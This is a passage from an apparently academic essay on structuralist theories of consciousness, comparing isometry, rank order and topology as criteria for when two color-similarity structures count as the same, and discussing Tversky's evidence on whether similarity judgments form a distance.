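# Similarity measures and the criterion of sameness of representational structure

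## Quality spaces and the structuralist claim about experience

The phenomenal character of an experience is what it is like to have it, such as the look of red, the smell of mint, or the sound of a chord. Philosophers disagree about whether each experience has its character by itself or gets it from its relations to other experiences. Structuralists about consciousness think the character comes wholly or partly from these relations. For them, red looks the way it does because of how similar it is to other colors, such as its being close to orange and far from green.

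If that is right, one could in principle compare the experiences of two people, or of a person and an animal or a machine, by comparing their webs. Researchers already make such comparisons with color ratings, brain recordings and neural networks. Each comparison needs a criterion of sameness, a rule for when two webs count as the same. Several criteria are available, and two systems can meet one but not another. For example, the distances between colors might be equal for two people, or only have the same rank order, or the two webs might share only their overall shape.

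### From color judgments to a quality space

A quality space is an ordering of experiences by how similar they are to one another. For color, the usual construction starts with simple questions, which Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, illustrate with blue: does purple or orange look more like it? People say purple. Experimenters can also ask for a direct rating of each pair. Either way the answers fill a dissimilarity matrix, a table that gives the judged difference between every pair of stimuli. Here is one with invented ratings, where 0 means identical and 10 means as different as colors get:

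| | red | orange | green | blue | purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0 | 2 | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| orange | 2 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| green | 9 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| blue | 8 | 9 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| purple | 4 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

If red differs from orange as much as orange differs from red, and the same holds for every other pair, *n* colors need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 judgments, so five colors need ten. The two nearest neighbors of green are blue and orange, those of purple are blue and red, and moving from neighbor to neighbor leads back to the start, so the colors form a ring. Wavelengths of light lie along a line, so the ring is not a copy of the physical stimulus. Saturation and lightness add two more dimensions, and the full color space is a lopsided solid. Models of other senses have other shapes, including a helix for pitch and a tetrahedron for taste.

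Multidimensional scaling is an algorithm that turns such a table into a picture by finding points in space whose distances match the entries as closely as possible or, in a weaker version, match only their order. The philosopher Austen Clark relied on the weaker version in 1993, and Kleiner (2024), in *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, examines Clark's construction step by step. Two stimuli count as the same quality if the viewer cannot tell them apart and can tell both from the same other stimuli. Judgments of relative similarity then order pairs of qualities by how close they are. Kleiner thinks the structure up to this point rests largely on experience. The last step, which Kleiner attributes to mathematical convenience, places the qualities in a Euclidean space. This adds numerical distances and infinitely many extra points for which no one made any judgment.

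The philosopher David Rosenthal builds the space from discrimination alone. The experimenter changes a stimulus until the viewer just notices a difference, and the distance between two colors is the smallest number of such steps from one to the other. Kleiner doubts this approach too, because people experience orange as closer to red than green is, but not as some number of steps away. The step count also depends on which changes of the stimulus the experimenter treats as continuous. So the space constructed for one viewer can be an order, a Euclidean solid or a set of step counts, depending on who constructs it.

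Research on smell shows how much a method's assumptions can shape the similarity structure it finds. In 1916 Hans Henning proposed a prism-shaped odor space with six primary odors at its corners. Paßler and Doerig recount that the six came from descriptions Henning and two collaborators made on a walk through a botanical garden. Participants then lined up unlabeled odors by similarity, and Henning read the lines as transitions between primaries. Because he had already assumed the six primaries, he was likely to find transitions between them. Later methods rely less on such assumptions, but the number of dimensions of odor space is still in dispute.

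### The same table for a brain or a network

The entries of a dissimilarity matrix can come from a system's internal activity as well as from judgments. When an artificial neural network is shown the same five colors, the activity of its *n* units in response to each color is a list of *n* numbers, which is a point in *n*-dimensional space. A common measure of the distance between the points for colors *a* and *b* is √Σ(*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ)², where *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are the activities of unit *k* in response to each color. The ten distances between pairs of colors fill a second table with the same rows and columns as the first. Recordings from neurons or brain scans can be used in the same way. A system's representational geometry is the arrangement of its internal responses given by these distances.

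The two tables may hold different quantities, ratings in one and differences in activity in the other, but their entries can still share a pattern. Psychologists call this second-order similarity. The brain's response to orange can be similar to its response to red without any neuron being orange. In 2009 Brouwer and Heeger reported that activity in V4, an area of the visual cortex, reflects the similarity structure of color space.

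### What structuralists claim

An early version of this idea appears in the *Aufbau* (1928), where Rudolf Carnap tried to characterize experiences entirely through one relation, the similarity that a subject recollects between them. Nelson Goodman doubted that a single relation was rich enough to recover the full character of experience. *Phenomenal Structuralism* (Chalmers 2012) considers the reply that a structuralist could use several relations, such as similarity in the red-green respect, the yellow-blue respect and brightness. But if a subject has only two experiences, and they differ in every respect, even these relations specify very little about what either is like.

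Chalmers prefers to state the structuralist's description in coordinates. Let *A* be the interval from −1 to 1. A place in the visual field is a pair of numbers in *A*², and a color is a triple in *A*³. A whole visual experience is then a function from *A*² to *A*³ that assigns a color to each place. This description is far richer than Carnap's relation, but Chalmers still finds a gap in it. If it adds only that the dimensions are dimensions of experience, it might also fit another subject's two-dimensional field of *sounds* with exactly the same mathematical form. A committed structuralist will answer that no such field is possible, because the difference between sight and hearing is itself structural.

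Most current work on brains refers to the version called neurophenomenal structuralism, which Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021) introduced in *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*. It assumes that an experience's location in a structure makes it the experience it is, and that neural structure mirrors that structure. The exact kind of mirroring is disputed. The first assumption leads to holism, since each color depends on all the others. Fink and colleagues accept the consequence that people with red-green color blindness experience every color, including blue, differently from people with typical vision.

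Fink and colleagues mostly defend a claim about method, that science can identify experiences only by their relations. Lyre (2022), in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, extends this to a claim about what experiences are. The theory covers only which experience a conscious state is, not when a state is conscious, so a network whose geometry perfectly matched human color space would not count as seeing colors on that basis alone.

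People can use this mathematics without accepting the structuralist thesis. Kleiner separates *structural* approaches, which describe experience with mathematical spaces, from *structuralist* ones, which hold that relations suffice to individuate experiences, that is, to make each one distinct from every other. The structuralist claim is much stronger, and it fails for any space in which two points have exactly the same relations, as happens when the space has a symmetry (an automorphism). Someone who believes in private, intrinsic qualities can still draw a color solid while denying that it captures everything about color experience.

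David Chalmers describes a less demanding position, which he calls weak methodological structuralism. It would place "structural phenomenal properties at the core of the science of consciousness" (quoted by Kleiner from a 2023 talk), and it leaves open whether anything lies outside the core. In *Structuralism in the Science of Consciousness*, Lee and Fink use the label "methodological structuralist" more narrowly, for someone who thinks that scientific methods yield knowledge of structural features only. Chalmers's position does not require that, and he thinks science may well look for the neural correlate of phenomenal redness.

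### From two tables to one experience

To get from a pair of dissimilarity matrices to a conclusion about two subjects, a structuralist needs four premises:

1. Structure fixes character: experiences at corresponding places in the same structure have the same phenomenal character.
2. The relevant structure is of a certain kind, for example graded similarity among colors.
3. Two structures of that kind are the same when they meet criterion *C*.
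4. Measurement shows that systems A and B meet *C*.

It follows that, if A and B both have experiences of the relevant sort, the corresponding ones are alike in character.

Most of the philosophical dispute is about the first premise. Chalmers rejects any robust form of it, and Negro (2025) also opposes it in *Three arguments against metaphysical structuralism in consciousness research*. Even people who accept the first premise need to examine the others.

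The first premise is nearly empty without the second. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928 that the members of any collection of the right size stand in some system of relations with any structure you like. A theory therefore has to specify which relations matter, and proposals differ. One option is to use distances. *Structural Constraints to Compare Phenomenal Experience* (Díaz-Boils, Tsuchiya and Signorelli, 2026) instead uses a partial order, in which some pairs of experiences are not comparable. Fink and colleagues are explicitly neutral on whether the structure involves distances.

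The fourth premise depends on behavior, at least on the human side. Paßler and Doerig stress that a quality space, which experimenters build from reports, is a proxy for the structure of experience. They consider it a reasonable proxy under normal conditions but a poor one when, for example, someone has coerced the participant.

Authors seldom state the third premise, probably in part because mathematics seems to supply it already. Lyre notes that isomorphic structures, those with a one-to-one mapping between them that preserves all relations, are structurally indistinguishable. This is true, but which structures count as isomorphic depends on which relations are listed. If the list contains exact distances, an isomorphism has to preserve every distance. If it contains only facts like "blue is closer to purple than to orange", an isomorphism may stretch the distances as long as their order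 survives. An author who stays neutral on the second premise has not specified this list, and so has not settled which structures are isomorphic.

Exact isomorphism never turns up in noisy data, so a usable criterion must also specify how close a match has to be. The looser phrase "structurally similar" doesn't specify this. Lyre defines it, in general, as having corresponding relations with the same number of arguments. Taken literally, that makes the color table above structurally similar to a table of driving times between five cities, since both relate things in pairs. Lyre then requires a structure-preserving mapping, which is a stronger demand, but its strength also depends on the list of relations.

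A second, more practical reason is that someone searching a single brain for the region that best fits a color space can rank the candidates and pick the best, which requires a score but no threshold for sameness. The lack of a threshold becomes a problem when the same score is used to judge whether two different minds have the same structure.

*Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* compares the color judgments of people with typical color vision, people with atypical color vision and the language model GPT-4. The judgments of the color-atypical group correlated at 0.57 with those of the typical group and at 0.67 with GPT-4's. These correlations are high enough that a researcher might well report a shared structure. An algorithm then paired up the colors without their labels, using only the pattern of similarities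 within each group. It matched 7.53% of the colors correctly between the two human groups, and 1.08% between the color-atypical group and GPT-4. According to the paper, the likely cause is a subtle difference in structure due to red-green deficiency. Whether the two human groups share a color structure therefore depends on whether the criterion is correlation or matching without labels.

### Necessary and sufficient readings

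"Same structure, same experience" can mean two things. On the necessary reading, subjects have the same experience only if their structures are the same, so different structures are evidence of different experiences. On the sufficient reading, subjects with the same structure must have the same experience.

Fink and colleagues propose a necessary condition: neural activity that fails to preserve the structure of color experience is not its proper neural correlate, however strong the statistical correlation, while activity that preserves the structure remains a candidate. Lyre's claim that place in a structure *fully* individuates an experience supports the sufficient reading as well, since two experiences with the same place could not differ in any other way.

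Chalmers's field of sounds threatens the sufficient reading. Paßler and Doerig also raise a worry about coincidence, using an example from Hilary Putnam in which an ant's trail in the sand happens to resemble Winston Churchill, though it has no connection with him. A neural pattern could match a color space by the same kind of coincidence. Paßler and Doerig therefore require that later brain processes use the pattern and that it shape the person's similarity judgments.

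How strict the criterion should be depends on which reading is used. If it requires equal distances, then on the necessary reading almost no two people share a color experience, because individual color spaces vary and, by holism, a difference anywhere in the space affects every color in it. Some structuralists may accept this consequence. If the criterion requires only that both structures form a ring, then on the sufficient reading hearing the scale would have the same character as seeing the hues, since musical notes also form a ring when notes an octave apart are treated as the same.

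## Isometry, rank order and topology as standards of sameness

Suppose every number in a table of color differences doubles. Red is still closer to orange than to green, the ratios between differences are unchanged, and the colors still form a ring. Whether the new table describes the same structure depends on the criterion of sameness. Each criterion is defined by its invariance class, the set of changes that don't matter. Two structures count as the same if some transformation in the class turns one into the other, so a bigger class makes a laxer criterion.

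### Four standards

Take two people's color spaces. Write *d*(*a*, *b*) for the difference between colors *a* and *b* in one person's space and *d*′ for differences in the other's. Let *f* pair each color in the first space with exactly one in the second, leaving none out. From strict to lax, the usual standards are:

1. Isometry: *d*′(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) = *d*(*a*, *b*) for every pair. In ordinary flat space this permits only rotations, reflections and shifts.
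2. Isometry up to scale: *d*′(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) = *c* · *d*(*a*, *b*), with the same positive number *c* for every pair. Ratios of differences survive.
3. Ordinal equivalence: *d*(*a*, *b*) < *d*(*p*, *q*) exactly when *d*′(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) < *d*′(*f*(*p*), *f*(*q*)). Only the ranking of differences survives.
4. Homeomorphism: *f* and its inverse are both continuous, so colors that get arbitrarily close together in one space also do so in the other.

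An isometry is an isometry up to scale with *c* = 1, and an isometry up to scale implies ordinal equivalence because multiplying every difference by *c* doesn't change their ranking. Ordinal equivalence usually implies homeomorphism, and always does if both spaces contain arbitrarily small differences. Otherwise it can fail to. For example, adding 1 to every difference between distinct colors preserves the ranking and still gives a legitimate distance, but no two colors are then closer than 1, so the continuous ring becomes a set of isolated points. None of these implications holds in reverse.

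Homeomorphism places no constraint on a finite list of colors. No color in the list has others arbitrarily close to it, so any one-to-one pairing of five colors with five other things is a homeomorphism. Finding a ring in five measured colors therefore requires an assumption about the colors in between.

Some standards don't fit on this ladder. *Categorical colour geometry* describes the structure that colors inherit from the mixing of lights, which allows comparisons of size between parallel color differences but not between arbitrary ones. A standard based on this structure would permit squashing a round color disk into an ellipse, which keeps parallel differences in proportion but changes the rank order of others. Taking the square root of every difference preserves the rank order but changes the proportions between parallel differences, so neither this standard nor ordinal equivalence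 implies the other. Some researchers work with still weaker geometries, such as those based on which colors lie between which others.

### Altered hue circles

Suppose an imaginary observer has a perfectly even hue circle, unlike the real one, with red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta spaced one unit apart around the rim. Opposite hues, such as yellow and blue, are then three units apart along the rim. This observer can be compared with other imaginary observers.

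One of them discriminates more finely among blues, so that cyan and blue are two units apart, as are blue and magenta. The ring is intact, but the distances and their ranking have changed. Cyan used to be as close to blue as to green, and now it is closer to green. This observer has the same hue structure as before by the topological standard, but a different one by the other three.

Real viewers differ in how well they discriminate colors. In *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*, Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues (2026) had eight people pick the odd one out of three colored blobs over thousands of trials, with all the colors at the same luminance. Everyone discriminated best near the gray of the background and worse farther from it, where the differences between people were also larger. But a threshold depends on noise as well as on distance. Someone may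 tell blues apart well because they lie far apart in that person's internal space, or because the internal signals are less noisy, and Hong and colleagues don't decide between these explanations. If noise is the explanation, the fine discriminator could have the same distances as everyone else. Rosenthal's construction excludes this possibility because it defines distance by counting just-noticeable steps.

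For another observer, every difference is replaced by its square root, so differences of 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 1.41 and 1.73. Their ranking is unchanged, so the circle is ordinally equivalent to the original, but the differences no longer add up. Red to yellow and yellow to green are each 1, but red to green is 1.41 instead of 2. The researcher's method of measurement can also produce this kind of change. If the even circle has a radius of one unit, measuring straight across it instead of around the rim gives 1, 1.73 and 2, which again preserves the ranking but not the ratios.

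People with typical vision may be a little like this observer. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Roxana Bujack and colleagues found that people perceive a large color difference as less than the sum of the small differences within it. Bujack suggested that color space might have an ordinary geometry plus a dampening function that shortens long distances, but could not prove it. Earlier evidence for these diminishing returns came from the luminance axis, and *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space* (2025) confirmed the effect from green to pink and from blue to orange.

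The last observer is a dichromat, who has two working types of cone cell instead of three. In an idealized red-green case, the circle folds flat along the axis from yellow to blue, so that red lands on green, magenta lands on cyan, and the ring becomes a line. Even if one ignores the color names, no one-to-one pairing of the ring's points with the line's can preserve their topology, because removing a point from the middle of a line splits it in two, which doesn't happen with a ring.

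| Change to the even hue circle | Isometry | Isometry up to scale | Ordinal equivalence | Homeomorphism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All differences doubled | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Square root of all differences | no | no | yes | yes |
| Finer discrimination among blues | no | no | no | yes |
| Circle folded into a line | no | no | no | no |

### Whether differences have sizes

The best reason to insist on isometry is that a color difference seems to have a size. If part of seeing red next to orange is seeing that they differ by *this much*, any laxer standard leaves out part of the experience. A strict standard also appeals to those who hold that sameness of structure is sufficient for sameness of experience, because it is less likely to treat different experiences as the same.

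Isometry is a problematic standard because it needs a unit that two people share. Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *What is a mathematical structure of conscious experience?*, point out that if the usual way of justifying a metric for experience supports one metric, it also supports every rescaled copy of it. It is hard to say what would make one person's red-orange difference twice as big as another's if all their other color differences were twice as big too. Colors that wash out move toward gray *within* a person's space, so they are not an example of the whole space shrinking.

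A better reply relies on comparisons between senses. If people can compare a color difference with a difference in pitch, then doubling only the color differences would change some of those comparisons, so color would have a scale relative to the other senses. Doubling the differences in every sense would still change no comparison. Someone who thinks differences in experience have sizes should therefore probably settle for isometry up to scale, applied to experience as a whole.

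Even this requires differences to stand in ratios, and it is unclear whether they do. Diminishing returns, where a large difference is judged to be less than the sum of the smaller ones that make it up, look like evidence that differences have sizes, since a bare ranking has no sums. *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments* reports a related result for lightness. A model that gave each patch a position on a scale predicted at most about 59% of people's responses, and one that also rescaled the differences between positions predicted slightly more than 70%. But the behavioral data alone don't rule out the possibility that experience contains only comparisons and that the rescaling happens later, when the person turns what they see into an answer.

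Ennis and Zaidi (2019), in *Geometrical structure of perceptual color space*, had people set the color that looked halfway between two others, a task that needs no numbers. By Varignon's theorem, the midpoints of the four sides of any quadrilateral form a parallelogram, so the settings can show whether the judgments support a geometry in which this theorem holds. Whether they did depended on the mental representation that people used in judging similarity. "Halfway" in this task means equally different from both ends, so people only had to compare differences. Comparisons alone can therefore produce data with a rich geometry, and mathematicians have worked out how much geometric structure they can support.

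### How much rank order fixes

If there are enough colors, we can build a ruler by comparing the differences between them, even though a ranking seems to contain much less information than a set of distances. Suppose differences add up along the shortest path between two colors. The midpoint is then equally far from both ends, and no other color is closer to both, so comparisons alone are enough to find it. The same procedure finds the quarter points, the eighths and so on. We can then measure any other difference by finding a stretch of the ruler equal to it.

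Le Gouic (2015), in *Recovering metric from full ordinal information*, turned this idea into a theorem. A space is geodesic if every two points have a midpoint at half the distance from each. If every comparison of distances gives the same result in two complete geodesic spaces, the spaces are isometric up to scale, so the second and third standards on the list are equivalent for such spaces.

The older, Euclidean version dates from the 1960s, when the psychologist Roger Shepard considered an idealized case in which the points fill the whole space. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Multidimensional Scaling, Including Internal Unfolding and External Unfolding* (Arias-Castro, Berenfeld and Kane, 2023) reconstructs his argument. If a mapping preserves all comparisons of distance, points equally far from a given point stay equally far from it, so the mapping takes spheres to spheres. By a known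 result in geometry, such a mapping is either an isometry up to scale or involves an inversion, which turns space inside out around a sphere. An inversion would scramble the order of nested spheres, so the mapping can only combine rotation, reflection, translation and scaling.

Real data are finite, and Kleindessner and Luxburg (2014), in *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding*, proved the long-standing conjecture that all the distance comparisons among a large finite set of points approximately fix their arrangement, up to those same transformations. According to the restatement by Arias-Castro (2015) in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, the points must become dense in a bounded, connected, open region that meets some further requirements. Arias-Castro and colleagues later showed that much weaker conditions are enough, since the points only need to become dense in some small ball and the comparisons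 can all be of the form "is A closer to B or to C?" *Local Ordinal Embedding* (2014) shows that, in the limit of many points, comparisons between nearby points are enough.

So rank order is a surprisingly strong standard, if the conditions hold. They can fail in several ways.

The rank order of distances can fail to fix the shape of a set of points when the points don't fill a region of the space. For example, a row of grays from black to white can be drawn as a straight line on a page, then bent into an arc of up to half a circle. The straight-line distance between two grays still grows with their separation along the row, so the rank order stays the same although the shape has changed. Knowing that the space has only one dimension rules out the bent version, but it remains possible in a plane or a solid. Experiments often sample only a gray scale or one ring of hues, and neither fills any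 part of the three-dimensional color solid.

The number of dimensions also has to stay fixed, because with *n* − 1 dimensions one can place *n* colors at equal distances from one another and then move them slightly to produce any ranking of the distances. The type of question matters too. *Lens depth function and k-relative neighborhood graph* (2016) notes that, for points on a line, asking only which of three items is the most central determines their order, up to reversal, but not their spacing.

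Then there is the number of points. With three colors, a ranking says which side of a triangle is longest and which is shortest, and this fits a nearly equilateral triangle as well as a nearly flat one. For any finite set, each point can shift slightly without changing the order of the distances, as *Fast Stochastic Ordinal Embedding with Variance Reduction and Adaptive Step Size* (2019) points out. How much they can shift depends on the gaps. *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding* (2019) gives an explicit bound for points on a line of length 1, including both ends. If every place on the line is within *α* of some point, any arrangement with the same comparisons is within 2*α*(log₂(1/*α*) + 3/2) of the original after rescaling. For evenly spaced points this works out as follows:

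| Points on the line | Largest possible error, as a share of the line's length |
|---|---|
| 6 | at most 96% |
| 51 | at most 16% |
| 501 | at most 2.3% |

These are worst-case guarantees, and actual errors may be far smaller. Still, six points guarantee almost nothing, and filling a three-dimensional cube at a spacing of 51 points per line would take about 130,000 colors. The theorems also assume that every comparison is correct.

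For color, I would worry most about the assumption that distances add up, except that the worry belongs to anyone who accepts diminishing returns.

Le Gouic shows that the result fails without the geodesic condition, because a suitable stretch of all the distances leaves every comparison unchanged. From the square-root observer's comparisons, for example, a scaling algorithm that fits an ordinary flat map would recover the original even circle, with no sign of the shrinkage. If Bujack's dampening suggestion is right, a flat map of typical viewers' comparisons would also hide the shrinkage and overstate the large differences. Rank order can therefore determine how the colors are arranged without determining how large the differences between them look.

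The strongest objection to rank order as the standard for experience comes from an extreme stretch. Suppose that for one observer, each difference *d* between distinct hues becomes 10 + *d*/100. On the even circle, red now differs from yellow by 10.01 and from cyan by 10.03. The differences keep their order, so by the ordinal standard a rainbow looks the same to this observer as to everyone else. Yet this observer would see the rainbow's colors as almost equally unrelated to one another. A defender of rank order can reply that no real viewer could detect such tiny differences between differences, so the order would not survive. That makes the case unlikely to occur, but it doesn't explain why the sizes of the differences should be irrelevant if it did.

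### Kleiner and Ludwig's test

Part of this dispute is about which parts of the mathematics belong to experience and which only help to describe it. Researchers have usually justified a structure by checking that its points correspond to qualities of experience and that its axioms hold. Kleiner and Ludwig show that this test is too easy to pass. Any set of colors can be given a topology in which every subset is open, and also one that divides the colors into two arbitrary groups. The two topologies are incompatible, yet both satisfy the axioms, and this can be established without examining any colors.

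Their own definition uses variations, which are changes from one experience to another, together with a record of what each quality turns into. A mathematical structure is a structure *of* experience if it meets two conditions:

1. The sets it is built on consist of aspects of experience, such as qualities.
2. For each of its relations or functions, there is an aspect of experience that changes in exactly those variations that fail to preserve the relation or function.

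This ties the question to invariance classes, since the variations that leave the aspect alone must be the ones that the structure allows.

Kleiner and Ludwig's main example has three color chips, one of which stays the same as a reference. Suppose the left chip looks less similar to the reference than the right one does. If the two chips swap colors, their order flips, and the new color on the left is not experienced as the less similar one. If both chips change to other colors in the same order, the left chip is still experienced as less similar. The experience of relative similarity changes exactly when the order does, so the order passes their test. They assume here that the order is transitive, which they regard as an empirical question.

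The order passes partly because they define it by how similar the colors are *experienced* to be. On the view that people see the colors and only afterward judge their similarity, the similarity is not part of the experience, and the order fails too. Kleiner writes elsewhere that people do not experience colors as having a partial order. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because the test requires only an experience that tracks the order, and a person can have that without experiencing anything mathematical.

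In *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, an earlier version of the same paper, Kleiner and Ludwig (2023) also apply the test to metrics, which fail it. One reason they give is that a metric is built partly on the real numbers, which mathematicians construct from infinite sequences of fractions, and no quality of experience is anything like that. This argument seems weak, because a road isn't a sequence of fractions either, and it still has a length. Their better reason, which is also Kleiner's objection to Rosenthal's step counts, is that they doubt people experience even whole-number distances as numbers.

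The view that experienced differences have sizes doesn't require people to experience numbers, though. They would only need to experience one difference as about twice another, which is a relation between differences with no numbers in it. Kleiner and Ludwig don't test that relation, so isometry up to scale is still open.

The order that passes their test is also the kind that the uniqueness theorem requires, since comparing two colors, B and C, with a reference color A means judging which of them is closer to A. If colors formed a dense region of a Euclidean space, the comparisons in experience would fix a metric up to scale, even if the metric were only a description.

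### Whether topology is enough

Topology is attractive as a standard because it ignores variation that isometry and rank order count as a difference in structure. Under a topological standard, two people whose discrimination thresholds differ slightly among the blues can share a color structure, but a dichromat and a typical viewer can't. This roughly matches most people's intuitions.

But sameness of topology is much too weak as a sufficient condition. Hues and musical notes both form rings. If mixtures of tastes fill in the tetrahedron that some models use for taste, the result is a solid without holes, which is homeomorphic to the color solid. By this standard, tasting and seeing colors would have the same character. The helix for pitch uncoils into a line, and the grays from black to white also form a line. Within color, stretching the blues to take up nearly the whole hue circle and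 squeezing red, yellow and green into a sliver would leave the topology unchanged.

Kleiner and Ludwig find a topology that passes their test, but it is a topology of places in the visual field. They start from the view that people experience some groups of places as unified regions, and argue that overlaps and combinations of these regions also seem to be regions. One may doubt that two small patches at opposite edges of the field combine into a unified region. Even if the argument is right, it concerns where things appear, so it does not support homeomorphism as the standard for how similar colors are.

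A structuralist could treat shared topology as necessary but not sufficient for sameness. The match between taste and color would then not show that the two are the same, but if one person's hues form a ring and another's form a line, their hue experiences would still differ. Testing even this condition against measurements requires an assumption about how to fill the gaps between the sampled colors, and with a coarse enough sample, a ring with one wide gap is hard to tell from a line.

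## Whether human similarity judgments form a distance

Researchers who build a table of color differences usually ask about each pair once and never ask how similar red is to itself. They fill in the diagonal with zeros and use the same number for red against orange as for orange against red. Asking about each pair in both orders, and about each color against itself, would take 25 judgments for five colors instead of ten. It would show whether the answers behave like distances, which comparing tables by isometry assumes.

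A dissimilarity δ is a distance, or metric, if it satisfies three axioms:

1. Minimality: δ(*a*, *b*) ≥ δ(*a*, *a*) = 0. Everything is equally similar to itself, and nothing is more similar to a thing than the thing itself.
2. Symmetry: δ(*a*, *b*) = δ(*b*, *a*).
3. The triangle inequality: δ(*a*, *b*) + δ(*b*, *c*) ≥ δ(*a*, *c*). A detour through *b* is never a shortcut.

These demands are so weak that a table with a 1 for every pair of different colors meets all three. Even so, Tversky (1977) argued in *Features of Similarity* that human judgments give reason to doubt each of them.

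### Tversky's evidence

Minimality fails in some confusion data. When people judge whether two stimuli are the same, their probability of answering "same" to an identical pair varies with the stimulus. In recognition experiments, people often mistake an item for a particular other item more frequently than they identify it correctly. These results count against minimality only if response probability measures similarity, as many psychologists assume.

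Tversky's evidence against symmetry is more extensive. He first used 21 pairs of countries, with one country in each pair more prominent than the other. Of 69 students, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its converse. This preference might only reflect how people talk, so two further groups of 77 rated the similarity of the same pairs on a 20-point scale, and one group saw the countries in the opposite order from the other. Average ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first, as in "the degree to which Poland is similar to the USSR". Ratings of geometric figures showed the same pattern, but later experiments found asymmetric ratings only under rather narrow conditions.

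Confusions between letters are also asymmetric, and psychologists had usually attributed this to a preference for answering with certain letters. Tversky and Yoav Cohen used a task in which the only answers were "same" and "different". They showed 32 people two block letters, each for about a millisecond. One was a standard that the person knew in advance. When one letter contained the other, as E contains F, people wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time if the standard was the larger letter and 12.4% if it was the smaller. Tversky found a similar imbalance in older data on Morse code. Of 555 pairs of signals with different lengths, 336 drew more "same" answers when the shorter signal came first, and 181 when the longer one did.

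Judgments of color similarity can also be asymmetric. In 1975 Eleanor Rosch fixed one color at the center of a semicircular board and had people place another at a distance that represented how different it felt. They placed an off-red closer to a fixed pure red than they placed the pure red to a fixed off-red.

Tversky challenges the triangle inequality with an example adapted from William James instead of an experiment. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbors, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Suppose the three differences are 2, 3 and 9. The inequality fails because 2 + 3 is less than 9. But if we add 4 to each number, we get 6, 7 and 13, which have the same ranking and satisfy the inequality. Adding a large enough constant makes the inequality hold for any finite set of differences, so judgments that fix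 only the order of the differences, or only the intervals between them, cannot refute it. Tversky accepts this and concludes only that the inequality is a poor foundation for a theory of similarity.

The example also mixes geographic and political similarity. Cuba is far from Russia in geography and was far from Jamaica in politics, so neither kind of similarity violates the inequality by itself. The violation arises when people judge each pair by the respect in which it is most alike. Something similar could happen with colors if people judged some pairs by hue and others by lightness.

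### The contrast model

Tversky proposed to replace points in a space with sets of features. If *a* has the features *A* and *b* has the features *B*, the similarity of *a* to *b* is

*s*(*a*, *b*) = θ*f*(*A* ∩ *B*) − α*f*(*A* − *B*) − β*f*(*B* − *A*)

The three sets are the features that *a* and *b* share, those that only *a* has, and those that only *b* has. The function *f* measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights that depend on the task. When people judge how similar *a* is to *b*, they attend mainly to *a*, the subject of the comparison, so α is larger than β.

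Take the letters again, and count each stroke as one feature with a salience of 1. E has four strokes and F has three, all of which E shares. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2:

- F to E: 3 − 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.8
- E to F: 3 − 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0 = 2.2

So F is more similar to E than E is to F. Minimality also fails, since E's similarity to itself is 4 while F's is 3. The same analysis might apply to Rosch's colors if a pure red has all the features of an off-red and more.

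The asymmetry depends on the wording of the question. If people judge how similar two letters are *to each other*, Tversky expects α and β to be equal, which makes both scores 2.5. Tversky also regards symmetry as a useful approximation in many contexts. The contrast model even includes some metric spaces as special cases. If θ is 0 and the other two weights are 1, dissimilarity is the total salience of the features the items don't share, which is a true distance as long as saliences add up.

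### Symmetric spaces with biased judgments

Defenders of geometric models answered that a distance could still lie underneath the asymmetric data. In 1978 Carol Krumhansl proposed that judged dissimilarity depends on how crowded the space is around each item. If *d* is an ordinary distance and *h* is the local density of items, the judged dissimilarity is

*D*(*a*, *b*) = *d*(*a*, *b*) + *u* · *h*(*a*) + *v* · *h*(*b*)

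When *u* is larger than *v*, an item in a crowded region seems farther from an isolated item than the isolated item seems from it. Prototypes tend to have many near variants, so this gives the asymmetry Rosch found. An item's dissimilarity to itself is (*u* + *v*) · *h*(*a*), which varies with density, so the judgments violate minimality even though *d* satisfies it.

Robert Nosofsky argued in 1991 for a more general view, in which similarity is symmetric and each item also has its own bias. This can be a response bias, such as a readiness to give a certain answer, or come from the stimulus, if some items are easier to perceive or remember. Cohen and Tversky's letter task rules out a preference for naming particular letters, but not a bias tied to the standard. The trials came in blocks with one standard each, so people may have said "same" more freely when the standard was E.

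These accounts are closer to Tversky's than they look. If saliences add, the contrast model implies that

*s*(*a*, *b*) − *s*(*b*, *a*) = (α − β)(*f*(*B*) − *f*(*A*))

The asymmetry between two items is a difference between two numbers, one for each item. In Krumhansl's model the numbers are densities, and in Nosofsky's they are biases. All three models predict that, for any three items, the asymmetries from *a* to *b*, from *b* to *c*, and from *c* back to *a* sum to zero. We therefore can't determine from such asymmetries whether the extra number is a salience, a density or a bias.

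They also leave a distance that one can recover. Averaging the two orders, the obvious remedy, removes the asymmetry but not its cause. In Krumhansl's model the averages still make every item in a crowded region look too far from everything else. The remedy is to subtract the self-comparisons as well:

*d*(*a*, *b*) = ½[*D*(*a*, *b*) + *D*(*b*, *a*)] − ½[*D*(*a*, *a*) + *D*(*b*, *b*)]

In the contrast model, with dissimilarity as the negative of similarity, the same formula gives a multiple of the total salience of unshared features, which is again a distance. For E and F it gives −2.5 + 3.5 = 1. So even Tversky's own model yields a metric when features are additive. The formula is hard to apply in practice because researchers rarely collect the diagonal, which holds each item's similarity to itself. People asked to *rate* pairs of identical colors will probably give every pair the top score,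 so any differences in self-similarity would have to come from confusion data.

### Quantum models and the order of colors

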